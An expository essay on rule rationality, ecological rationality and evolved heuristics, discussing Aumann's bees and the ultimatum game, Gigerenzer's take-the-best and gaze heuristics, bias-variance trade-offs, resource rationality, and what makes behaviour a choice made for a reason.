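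When a bee's usual flowers are empty, its best act is to look for food elsewhere. But the bee follows the rule of going by experience, so it learns which flowers give nectar and then visits those. The mechanism behind the rule is a learning window, a period early in life after which the bee can no longer learn such things. Aumann compares this to children, who never learn to speak if they haven't done so by a certain age. He says that in an open field, flowers that gave nectar in a bee's first weeks will go on giving it, so natural selection has not equipped bees to try something else.

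Whether this is the best rule depends on how often the nectar fails. Suppose a bee that keeps sampling other colours always loses 5% of the nectar it could collect in its lifetime. A bee with a fixed preference loses half if the colours switch halfway through its life, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a switch is s, the fixed bee collects 1 − 0.5s of the maximum on average and the sampler collects 0.95, so the fixed preference is better as long as s is below 10%. If a switch affects all the fixed bees at once, and each type multiplies in proportion to the nectar it collects, the better rule is the one with the higher geometric mean, as in Robson's lotteries, and the threshold falls to about 7%.

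The switch was certain in Bertsch's field. Aumann assumes that it almost never happens elsewhere, but he offers no measurements, and real flowers fade and give way to others during a season. His explanation is plausible, but testing it would require finding out how often the flowers bees use fail within a bee's lifetime, and what bees would lose by continuing to learn.

### Turning down twenty marks

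Aumann's other main case is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in the early 1980s. Two strangers in separate rooms have 100 German marks to divide. The proposer suggests a division, which the responder can only accept or reject. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn who the other was. A responder who only wants money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing.

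People play differently. Aumann reports that most proposers offered 35 or more, and that responders usually turned down offers of 20. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) summarises many studies in which most proposers offered 40% to 50% of the money, and about half of the responders rejected offers below 30%.

A responder who is offered 20 marks does best to take them. But she follows a rule, in Aumann's words "don't let people kick you in the stomach", which works through pride, self-respect, insult and revenge. In everyday life, someone who accepts a bad deal may get a reputation for it and be offered more bad deals. In the experiment nobody will find out, so refusing costs her 20 marks and gains her nothing. Aumann considers this anonymity as contrived as the switch in Bertsch's field.

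### How refusals could evolve

Refusing might persist even if it never benefited the responder, provided she lost very little by it. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson explored this possibility in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995), using a game over 40 units. If all proposers offer 9 and all responders refuse anything less, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only her own strategy. A proposer who offered less would get nothing, and a responder loses nothing by being ready to refuse, because nobody offers her less than 9. Game theorists have traditionally dismissed such equilibria, since a responder who did receive an offer of 5 would gain by accepting it. That leaves only the equilibrium with the smallest possible offer.

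Gale and colleagues used a simulation to test whether trial and error would also lead to the smallest offer. In their model, strategies that earned more than average became more common, and every offer and every minimum demand from 1 to 40 was equally common at the start. The proposers ended up offering 9, a little over a fifth of the total. The researchers then added a few players who kept picking up unsuitable strategies by mistake. When responders were ten times as prone to mistakes as proposers, the offer stayed at 9. It fell to 7 when both were equally prone, and to 1 when responders were a hundredth as prone.

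A game with only two offers shows why. A high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if she accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A proposer earns 3y on average from low offers and 2 from high ones, so high offers are better when y is below two-thirds. Responders benefit from accepting low offers only if they receive some, so there is very little pressure for y to rise once nearly all proposers make high offers. Random mistakes push y towards a half, because a responder who chooses at random refuses half the time. High offers can last indefinitely if mistakes are at least about six times as common among responders as among proposers. Gale and colleagues think responders would be more careless because they have little at stake when offers are low.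 They also warn against giving much weight to the figure of 9, because it depends on the details of the model.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023) challenged the model. They found that its result depends on a bias in the mistakes, which in the two-offer game make half of the careless responders refuse. They also compared several models with experimental data on the lowest offers people will accept. If refusing brings no benefit, very low minimums should be the most common and higher ones progressively rarer, but real responders do not show this pattern. The data do not rule out models in which refusing does bring a benefit.

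Nowak and colleagues had proposed such a model, in which the benefit comes from reputation. They simulated 100 players who met in random pairs and each played about 50 rounds per generation in each role. A player's strategy was the amount she offered and the minimum she would accept. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited both numbers with small random changes. When players knew nothing about one another's past, offers and minimums fell almost to zero. The researchers then let some players hear about each accepted deal. A proposer now offered the smaller of her usual amount and the lowest offer she knew the responder had accepted. As more players heard about each deal, offers and minimums both rose to nearly half.

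Suppose again that proposers can make only a high offer h or a low offer l, both less than half of the total, and that everyone makes high offers and refuses low ones. A player who would accept a low offer does equally well, because nobody makes one, so her type can spread by chance. Once there are enough such players, making low offers earns more, and eventually everyone makes and accepts low offers. But suppose that high proposers sometimes learn who would accept a low offer, and so reduce their offers to those players by an average of a. Those players then earn less than the others, and their type no longer spreads by chance. If some players offer and demand h and the rest offer and accept l, the first type takes over when its share of the population exceeds h − a. With h = 0.4 and a = 0.1, it needs more than 30%.

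The near-equal division depends on an added assumption that no player may demand more as a responder than she would keep as a proposer. Without this limit, responders whose minimum was widely known could demand nearly everything, so the model explains why people refuse low offers better than it explains why they settle near half. It supports Aumann's account of where the rule came from, but it does not explain why people make no exception when nobody will learn of their choice.

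### Being seen to follow a rule

One reason not to make exceptions is that other people may respond to the rule itself. An army known to treat all its prisoners well gives enemy soldiers less reason to fight to the death. If it decided case by case, they could not count on good treatment. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) gives this example and analyses such rules as commitments. In its model, a player can decide to treat several different games as one, and her opponent can see that she does.

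For example, two players face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
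| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Players who choose the best act in each game defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1, so they average only 5 across the two games even if they cooperate in the stag hunt. If both players instead treat the two games as one, they can cooperate in it but be disposed to defect in both if either starts to distinguish them. Defecting against a cooperator earns no more on average than cooperating, so neither has a reason to defect. Both get 9, although each would have earned more in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting.

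This works only because each player can see whether the other distinguishes the games. A player who secretly distinguished them could defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the stag hunt, for an average payoff of 9.25. Heller and Winter show that if nobody can observe how others group the games, the only equilibria left are those in which everyone is act-rational.

Observing a rule may also cost something. In *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (2012), the economist Dimitry Rtischev models two populations playing an ultimatum game over 100 units, in which any agreement gives each player at least 5. A responder can pay 1 to display her decision rule, and a proposer can pay 2 to be able to read it. The best rule to display is to refuse anything below 95. If nobody displays or reads rules, proposers offer 5 and responders accept. This state is stable because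 a single responder who displayed a tougher rule would pay 1 and no proposer would read it.

A population in which every responder displays the tough rule is not stable. Proposers can save the cost of reading by assuming that every responder is tough. But once nobody reads, responders can save the cost of displaying and accept whatever they get. Proposers then do better by reading again, because they can offer 5 to anyone who displays nothing. The proportions keep cycling around a point at which about 98% of responders are tough and only about 1% of proposers read responders' rules. At that point, responders earn 94 on average and proposers 5.

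Rtischev concludes that act rationality is the likelier outcome because it is stable and requires less of the players, though rule rationality can persist. His model does not match how people behave. In a survey of experiments he cites, proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers, whereas in the model's stable state and at the centre of its cycle nobody rejects an offer. The model still weakens the general claim that evolution favours rule rationality, because a commitment benefits a player only if enough other players can detect it easily. In the anonymous laboratory game, they cannot detect it at all.

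### How many exceptions a rule may have

In his 2017 lecture, Aumann says that people's rules of thumb are often optimal in the sense that no other rule gives a better result in most situations. But "refuse low offers unless nobody will hear about it" is also a rule. It does as well as "refuse low offers" when others will find out, and better when they won't. If we may add exceptions freely, the best rule will prescribe the best act in every situation, and rule rationality will be the same as act rationality. Philosophers have raised the same objection to rule utilitarianism.

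We can also go wrong by making the class of situations too broad. Aumann says that eating when hungry is rule-rational, and he mentions survivors of concentration camps who died because they ate too much after their release. Eating one's fill is a good rule for hungry people in general, but it can kill people who have been starving for months. Whether the survivors followed a good rule therefore depends on which class we choose. If we may choose the class after seeing what someone did, we can call nearly anything rule-rational, because almost any blunder belongs to some class in which similar behaviour usually works.

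The cost of telling situations apart could determine the relevant class. Suppose refusing a low offer costs 20, but brings 30 later if others hear about it, which happens 95% of the time. Compared with someone who always accepts, a person who always refuses gains 0.95 × 30 − 20 = 8.5 on average. Someone who refuses only when others will hear gains 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus the cost of finding out whether they will. The simple rule is therefore better if finding out costs more than 1. Observation by others can also determine the class, as in Heller and Winter's model, because a player seen making exceptions may lose the advantage of commitment.

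These limits make Aumann's claim testable. If responders refuse low offers because they confuse the experiment with everyday bargaining, they should refuse less often with enough practice and enough money at stake. Gale and colleagues expect some learning of this kind, but they think people bring habits from bargaining outside the laboratory, where refusing can protect a reputation or just mean looking for a better deal elsewhere, and that these habits can be hard to change. There is also evidence that people learn at least part of the rule. Heller and Winter cite an experiment in four countries in which the lowest acceptable offer was substantially lower in Israel and Japan than in Slovenia and the United States. A purely inherited rule would not easily explain this difference, but Aumann allows for cultural as well as biological evolution.

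### What Aumann would advise

Aumann says that rule rationality describes how people behave and that he does not recommend it. He would tell the student to take the 20 marks, though he admits he might not take them himself. He generally thinks it is foolish to follow a rule when another act would be better, unless working out the best act is too much trouble. His analogy with utilitarianism fails on this point, because Mill and Harsanyi were proposing how people ought to act.

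Many people expect a theory of rationality to tell us how we ought to choose, and Sugden (1991) examines rational-choice theory as a theory of this kind. By that standard it is irrational for someone who wants money to refuse the 20 marks, and Aumann's own advice implies the same. Aumann calls the rule rational, rather than the act, because the rule served the people who had it. This sense of rationality is close to biological rationality, except that it also covers rules that people pick up from one another.

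He sometimes makes a stronger claim. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Economics embracing our warts and all selves*, he told an audience that rules of thumb "are almost always beneficial because they evolved". But a rule can survive just by doing well enough against the alternatives that actually arose, so it may still have flaws like the worms' circular preferences.

*Naturalized rationality, evolutionary psychology and economic theory* (2013) raises the more basic objection that evolution cannot explain what makes an action rational. It concludes that Aumann's synthesis fails and amounts to a call for more evolutionary explanations within behavioural economics. This seems right about the word "rational", but it doesn't refute his explanations. If pride evolved because it protected people's reputations, that explains why the student turns down the money, but she has still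 made a mistake if money is all she wants.

### Selten's umbrella

Aumann's best examples of sensible rules are ones that people adopted deliberately. His fellow game theorist Reinhard Selten always carried an umbrella, even in the Negev desert in summer. Aumann says Selten was tired of being caught without one in Germany, where a sunny day can quickly turn wet, so he decided to take it everywhere and could not be bothered to change the rule for a trip to Israel. Aumann himself fastens his seat belt even to drive around the block at 10 kilometres an hour. He says he could make the trip three times in the time it would take to work out whether it was long enough to justify the belt.

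We can explain these cases without a separate notion of rule rationality. Adopting a rule is itself an act, and it can be the best act available if thinking takes time and effort. Selten knew what the umbrella rule would save him, compared it with deciding afresh every day, and could give it up if it became a nuisance. Bees never compared a learning window with lifelong learning. If Aumann is right about its origin, they have the window because their ancestors did better with it than rival bees did without it, and a bee cannot reconsider the window when its flowers run out of nectar.

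Being able to revise a rule matters more than being conscious of it. Aumann thinks that someone who had picked up the umbrella habit unconsciously would probably still change it after moving to Israel. Similarly, the student in the ultimatum game may never have chosen her rule, but she can ask whether it makes sense in a game where nobody will learn what she did. If she still refuses the 20 marks, she needs a reason that applies to this game, such as caring more about rejecting an unfair division than about the money.

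## Are evolved heuristics rational because they suit their environment?

Selten's umbrella rule spared him a daily decision, but it meant carrying an umbrella on dry days. Economists and psychologists often defend heuristics as trade-offs like this, which give slightly worse answers for much less effort. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd go further and argue that a heuristic can give better answers than a more thorough method, even if thinking takes no effort, as long as it fits the structure of the environment where the agent uses it. They call this fit ecological rationality.

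On this view, consistency matters much less than success. Berg and Gigerenzer imagine a shopper who has no time to read a long catalogue, so she looks at the first and last items and takes the better one. She likes item a more than b, and b more than c. If the catalogue starts with c and ends with b, with a in the middle, she takes b. If it starts with a and ends with c, with b in the middle, she takes a. An economist who saw only her choices would conclude that she had reversed her preference between a and b. Yet her rule may serve her well if reading the middle pages would take more time than it is worth.

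### One good reason

Which city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne? Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a heuristic for such questions called take-the-best. Someone who uses it goes through these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls the most reliable cue, a feature that tends to go with a large population.
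3. If she knows that one city has the feature and does not know this of the other, she picks the first city and stops.
4. Otherwise she tries the next most reliable cue, and guesses if she runs out.

A cue's reliability, or validity, is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it can tell apart. Having a team in the top football league has a validity of 87%, because in 87% of the pairs where only one city has such a team, that city is larger. Hamburg and Cologne tie on the four best cues. Neither is the national capital, and both have hosted an exposition, have a top football team and lie on the intercity railway. The fifth cue is whether the city is a state capital. Hamburg is and Cologne is not, so she answers Hamburg, which is correct. She never gets to the sixth cue, a one-letter code on the city's licence plates, which points to Cologne. If she had counted all nine cues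 equally, the cities would have tied at five each.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying knowledge of the 83 largest German cities and tested them on all 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, a statistical method that calculates a weight for every cue, was right 65.7% of the time, even though it used the cities' real populations to calculate the weights. Take-the-best looked up fewer than 6 of the 20 available facts about each pair.

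Predicting new cases is a harder test than fitting known ones. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews a comparison of take-the-best with regression on 20 data sets, including one on dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each method was fitted to half of the cases and then used to predict the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better, using an average of 2.4 cues to regression's 7.7.

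### Catching a ball

When a ball is already high in the air, a fielder can use the gaze heuristic to catch it. She fixes her eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays the same. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a high ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, but according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, there is no evidence that brains solve such equations to catch a ball.

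The rule works because of geometry. Let h be the ball's height above her eyes and d its horizontal distance from her. The angle stays constant as long as h/d does. If the ball starts 20 metres up and 30 metres away, she must be 15 metres away when it has fallen to 10 metres, and 1.5 metres away when it has fallen to 1 metre. When h reaches zero, so does d, and she is where the ball comes down. If the angle grows, she is too close and should slow down or back up. If it shrinks, she should run faster towards the ball. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its spin or the strength of the wind.

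Dogs chasing a Frisbee also keep the angle constant, as do bats, birds and dragonflies chasing prey. People can use the heuristic deliberately too. If a runway rises in the windscreen, it is too far away to glide to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 used this to work out that they could not reach a runway.

### Why ignoring information can help

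The gaze heuristic succeeds because one angle contains all the information the fielder needs. Take-the-best discards facts that really do bear on the answer, so its success is more puzzling. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain it by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose someone estimates a value from a small sample. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average of the estimates she would make from all the samples she might have drawn. Variance measures how much those estimates differ from one another. Noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

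In an invented example, a bird predicts how much nectar it will get on its next visit to a patch of flowers. Half of all patches yield 12 units per visit on average and half yield 8, but the yield varies widely between visits to the same patch, with a variance of 36. The bird can predict the average yield of its past visits to this patch, or ignore them and predict 10, the average for all patches.

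| What the bird predicts | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 2 past visits | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Always 10 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| The average of 18 past visits | 0 | 2 | 36 | 38 |

After two visits, the bird predicts better if it ignores what it found. At nine visits the two methods do equally well, and after that the bird does better to use its experience. Which method is better also depends on the environment. If patches yielded 15 or 5 instead of 12 or 8, always predicting 10 would have a squared bias of 25, and the bird would do better to use its experience even after two visits.

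Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern in London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fit the sampled temperatures more closely, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days, because the flexible ones also followed chance ups and downs.

However, a bird that knew how much patches differ could beat both methods. It would give its two visits a weight of 2/11 and the general average a weight of 9/11, for a total error of about 39.3. The two visits were therefore useful, but the first method relied on them too heavily. Ignoring information can beat a method that relies entirely on the data, but it cannot beat an ideal statistician who already knows what kind of environment she is in. Gigerenzer would reply that animals and people seldom know this.

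Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues are related, and its bias can be low as well. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, describe conditions under which deciding on one cue introduces no bias compared with adding up all the cues. One condition is that each cue outweighs all the later ones together. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a city that wins on the first cue cannot lose overall, because the other weights add up to only 7. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report that such conditions were very common in 51 real data sets.

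A heuristic can suit its environment and still predict less well than a rival. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment in which the cues were unrelated to one another and each outweighed the later ones. Take-the-best had no bias there, but a version that also estimated the relations between cues predicted better because its variance was lower. The bias-variance formula also explains the city results only in outline, because it applies to squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is simply right or wrong.

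The encyclopedia also raises the question of who or what ranks the cues. To use take-the-best, a person has to know which cues are more reliable, and the count of 2.4 cues leaves out the effort of learning this. Natural selection might have ranked the cues for choosing a mate or avoiding poison, but it cannot have ranked those for comparing German cities. At most it could have given people a tendency to stop at the first good reason.

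### When most alarms are false

Accuracy is the right measure only if all mistakes are equally bad. A deer that hears a rustle can flee or stay. If it flees from nothing, it loses some feeding time, at a cost of c. If it stays and there is a predator, it pays a much higher cost, m. Let p be the probability of a predator. Fleeing costs (1 − p)c on average and staying costs pm, so the deer should flee whenever pm is greater than (1 − p)c, which means whenever

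p > c/(c + m).

If a false alarm does the deer 1 unit of harm (c) and a miss does 99 (m), the deer should flee whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Suppose that 2 rustles in 100 come from a predator. Over 100 rustles, a deer that always flees suffers 98 units of harm from false alarms, while one that never flees suffers 198 from its two misses. Always fleeing is therefore the better rule, even though the deer flees needlessly 98% of the time.

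Changing conditions can also favour a bias. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, describe models in which animals evolve to behave as if things were worse than they are. They do so when conditions vary from one generation to the next, because bad years do the most damage to a lineage's long-run growth, as in Robson's lotteries. When conditions differ from place to place and persist for several generations, the animals in the models evolve to be optimistic instead.

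### Does selection make believers rational?

Some philosophers have hoped that evolution would guarantee a measure of rationality. W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Daniel Dennett argued that natural selection should leave organisms with mostly true beliefs and mostly rational strategies. This supported his wider view that we can predict an organism's behaviour by assuming it acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires.

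Stephen Stich replied that selection can favour a way of reasoning that is usually mistaken. An animal that wrongly decides a food is poisonous only has to eat something else, while one that wrongly decides it is safe may die. Selection could therefore favour animals that judge food poisonous on very weak evidence, even though they would have more false beliefs than less cautious animals. Stich added that selection can act only on variants that happen to arise, and that it isn't the only cause of evolution, so the best way of reasoning may not arise or spread.

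His argument assumes that the cautious animal believes the food is poisonous. It might instead judge, correctly, that there is a 2% chance of poison, and leave the food alone because that risk is too high. The harm poison would do then affects the animal's behaviour, but its belief is still accurate. Dennett made this point himself in a 2009 paper with the psychologist Ryan McKay, though they accepted that some false beliefs might be adaptive, such as people's inflated opinions of themselves.

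Watching an animal avoid one food will not tell us which account is right, but the accounts differ when one belief has to guide several decisions. Suppose a photographer in a jeep hears a rustle and thinks there is a 2% chance of a leopard. Leaving the window open to a leopard would be 99 times as bad as closing it for nothing, so she should close it if the chance is above 1%. Missing the photograph would be only four times as bad as unpacking her camera for nothing, so she should leave the camera in its bag unless the chance is above 20%. If she had concluded that there was a leopard, she would have closed the window but also unpacked the camera. An agent that uses its beliefs in many ways therefore does better to keep them accurate and weigh the consequences of error separately for each decision. An animal that uses an alarm only to trigger flight gains nothing from this, and the cruder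 mechanism may take less energy. Stich is right that selection doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, but his argument is weakest for creatures like us, who use the same belief for many purposes.

### Better than rational?

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby were more confident in evolved minds. In their 1994 essay "Better than Rational", they argued that natural selection has given us many specialised mental mechanisms, each with built-in assumptions about one kind of problem, and that each solves its kind of problem better than general methods such as logic could. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle called the selection task.

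In a typical version of the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people get it wrong. *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep* (Brase, 2014) contrasts this with a version where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and the cards show a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 22-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 17-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby explain the difference by proposing that we evolved to catch people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

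Brase lists several rival explanations, including that people may have learned from experience how permission works, or that they may turn over the cards they expect to be most informative. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, someone who applied logic correctly would get both versions right. The evolved mechanism is better than logic only because it helps us pick out which situations are worth checking for cheats. That is an advantage for the same reason that the bird did well to start from the general average, but "better than rational" then means better than reasoning from scratch. Gigerenzer and Brighton also argue for a collection of specialised heuristics over one general method, although take-the-best, their favourite example, works as well for schools as for cities.

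Brase defends a standard called deep rationality, which judges thinking by how well it served survival and reproduction over evolutionary time. He divides the standard into areas such as self-protection, status, finding and keeping a mate, and caring for relatives. Each area has its own criteria for success, so he sees no reason to expect our choices to obey general principles such as transitivity.

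### What served the genes and what serves the person

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West object that fit to the environment is the wrong test of rationality, because what helped genes to spread may not help the person who carries them to get what she wants. Usually the same behaviour does both, since most people want to stay alive, but a couple who decide against having children are pursuing what they want at the expense of spreading their genes.

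The formula for when a deer should flee also shows how a rule can aid reproduction without serving the person who follows it. Suppose that men evolved a readiness to suspect their partners of infidelity because a man who missed the signs might raise another man's child. If a missed affair reduces a man's expected number of offspring nine times as much as a groundless suspicion does, the threshold for suspicion is a 10% probability of an affair. A man who wants a happy marriage and no children might consider a groundless accusation three times as bad as a missed affair, which puts his own threshold at 75%. If he accuses his wife when the probability is 20%, he is following a rule that may have helped his ancestors reproduce but makes him miserable.

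Stanovich and West also found that students who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the textbook answer to abstract reasoning problems. They think such students are better at overriding an evolved response that does not suit the task. The students may instead be better at guessing what the experimenter wants. But the argument about goals doesn't depend on these results. If rationality means pursuing one's own goals well, a heuristic's contribution to the survival of genes is irrelevant unless the person shares that goal.

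### When the environment has changed

Evolved behaviour can also go wrong because the environment has changed, which biologists call mismatch. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when they were scarce, but it can make people ill now that they are plentiful.

Fawcett and colleagues explain why many people expect a run of wins to continue when gambling, even when each result is independent of the last. In nature, food tends to come in clumps, so finding one berry is a good sign that there are more nearby. Someone who evolved to expect clumps would also see streaks in a roulette wheel. The standard example of this error used to be basketball fans' belief in "hot hands". But the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a mistake in the original statistical analysis, and correcting it gave some support to the fans.

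A researcher can make almost any mistake look sensible by inventing a past environment that suited it. Fawcett and colleagues therefore ask for models that predict which species should show a bias most strongly. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that depend on short-lived clumps of fruit or nectar than in animals that graze on grass. Testing this would require measuring both the biases and the environments of many species.

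Mismatch between past and present environments also separates two senses of rationality. Behaviour is biologically rational if it suited the circumstances that shaped it, and ecologically rational if it suits the environment where the agent uses it now. If the clumping explanation is correct, betting on a streak at roulette is biologically rational but not ecologically rational. Fawcett and colleagues blur this distinction by calling a rule ecologically rational because it suited the environment in which it evolved, even when it fails in a laboratory. The distinction is worth keeping because a gambler needs to know whether her rule works in the casino.

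People sometimes make fewer mistakes when a problem is presented differently. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and judged whether she was more probably a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the share of people making this mistake fell from 77% to 27% when the question was about frequency instead of probability. This may be partly because people don't always use "probable" in its mathematical sense.

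### The best program for a limited machine

None of this shows how well a creature with a small brain and little time could have done. Standard decision theory demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things she already accepts, so the theory requires her to know it, even if calculating it would cost more than she could win. She might first work out whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that takes time too, as does deciding whether to work that out.

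The computer scientist Stuart Russell avoids this regress by evaluating the whole program instead of each decision. In a 1995 paper, he and Devika Subramanian defined an agent as bounded optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all the programs that its machine could run, given the environments it may face. In symbols, if M is the machine, E the environments and U the utility function, the best program is the one that maximises

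V(program, M, E, U),

where V is the expected utility of running that program on M in E. The program need not calculate V, or represent it at all.

A hypothetical machine can run only two programs and loses 10 points for every second it takes to act. The thorough program finds an action worth 100 points but takes 6 seconds, so it scores 40. The quick one finds an action worth 80 points in 1 second, so it scores 70. On a machine ten times as fast, the thorough program would score 94 and the quick one 79. The quick program is therefore bounded optimal on the slow machine but not on the fast one.

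Bounded optimality also settles how many exceptions one of Aumann's rules should have, because the cost of telling situations apart counts against the program.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this idea to human minds under the name of resource rationality. They look for the mental procedure that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and computation used,

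among the procedures that a human brain could carry out. One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they start from. Suppose that a person's first guess is off by 32, that each adjustment halves the error, and that each costs as much effort as an error of 3. The total cost is 32 with no adjustments, 19 with one, 14 with two, 13 with three and 14 again with four. She should stop after three, which leaves her estimate 4 units too close to the starting point. Lieder and Griffiths found with two colleagues that people's anchoring increased when time was more costly and decreased when errors were, as this account predicts.

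Gigerenzer, by contrast, thinks some simple rules would do better than complex ones even if thinking took no effort. The bird example shows how the two claims can both be true. Ignoring its two visits was better than taking their average, regardless of how much effort thinking took. The ideal weighting was better still, but only by 0.7 of a unit, so it isn't worthwhile for a bird that would use up more than that on the calculation.

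Critics can reasonably complain that resource rationality is too flexible. When people don't behave as a model predicts, the researcher can add another limit on memory or attention until the behaviour counts as optimal, much as a biologist can try another currency when a foraging model fails. The account is testable only if someone measures the limits independently or changes them, as the anchoring experiment did with the penalty for taking longer.

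### Well designed or rational?

The economist Kenneth Arrow said that boundedly rational procedures are fully optimal once we account for the resources that computation uses. But a procedure can be optimal even if whoever carries it out is not rational. The pea's growth response may well be the best program a root can run, but it gives the plant no reasons for growing where it does. Russell's definition applies equally to a root, a thermostat and a person because it is a standard for designs, and when selection produces the design, nobody has chosen it. For the reasons Stich gave, selection also does not always find the best program.

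The standard still matters for judging people who do reason. We should not call someone irrational for stopping a calculation when continuing wasn't worth it, or for relying on one good reason when the others would have misled her. Process rationality has to be achievable by a finite mind, and bounded optimality gives us a way to say what such a mind can achieve.

We cannot tell which well-designed creatures are reasoning from how well their heuristics suit their environment. The pilots over the Hudson used the gaze heuristic as a step in an argument, concluding that the runway was out of reach and that they therefore had to land somewhere else. A dog catches a Frisbee by keeping the same sort of angle constant. The heuristic suits the environment in both cases, so that fit cannot be what makes the pilots' decision an instance of reasoning.

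## What turns a successful strategy into a choice made for a reason?

A woman is about to cut a steel pipe with a grinder when wind blows dust in her face, and she blinks. Then she remembers that the grinder will throw off sparks, so she puts on goggles. Blinking and putting on goggles both protect her eyes, but only putting on goggles seems like a choice she made for a reason.

A blink has a purpose too. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) takes a behaviour's biological purpose to be whatever effect helped an animal's ancestors often enough to explain why the species still has the mechanism behind it. A blink covers the eye and also separates the lashes from the eyebrow, but its purpose is to cover the eye, because only that effect kept out sand. Similarly, a mouse that runs away from a cat may also be running towards London, but no biologist would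 describe it as heading there. The animal need not think of the purpose in either case. The handout *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* lists the blink as an example of biological rationality.

Pursuing an end flexibly is not enough to make behaviour a choice made for a reason either. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel considered a process goal-directed if it can reach its end by different routes and compensates for disturbances along the way. The human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90% in this way, without deliberation. What an animal pursues can also differ from what it gains. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day in response to light, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators. The biologist Ernst Mayr used the word "purposive" only for behaviour that an animal performs because it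 mentally represents the goal. His definition fits the goggles case, but we still need to know what makes a representation the reason for an act.

### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Dennett thinks there was a reason for blinking long before anyone could state it. He calls such reasons free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that its foster parents will then bring it all their food. The chick doesn't know this, and natural selection has no mind in which to represent it. A biologist who works out the reason has still discovered something about cuckoos. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes Dennett's description of the living world as "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons".

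Dennett also holds that we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by doing so. He calls this taking the intentional stance. On this view, the difference between the blink and the goggles is a matter of degree. To predict the blink, we only need to know that something is approaching the eye. If we suppose that the woman wants to protect her eyes and expects sparks, we can predict that she will put on goggles, and also that she will use a visor if she can't find them, warn her apprentice, and leave the goggles off when she uses a handsaw.

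One can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and say that it closed the switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter condition, that talk of an animal's thoughts should bring together facts that would otherwise seem unrelated and allow predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". A physiologist might explain each chase separately, but would then miss what the chases have in common. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so describing that mechanism leaves nothing out.

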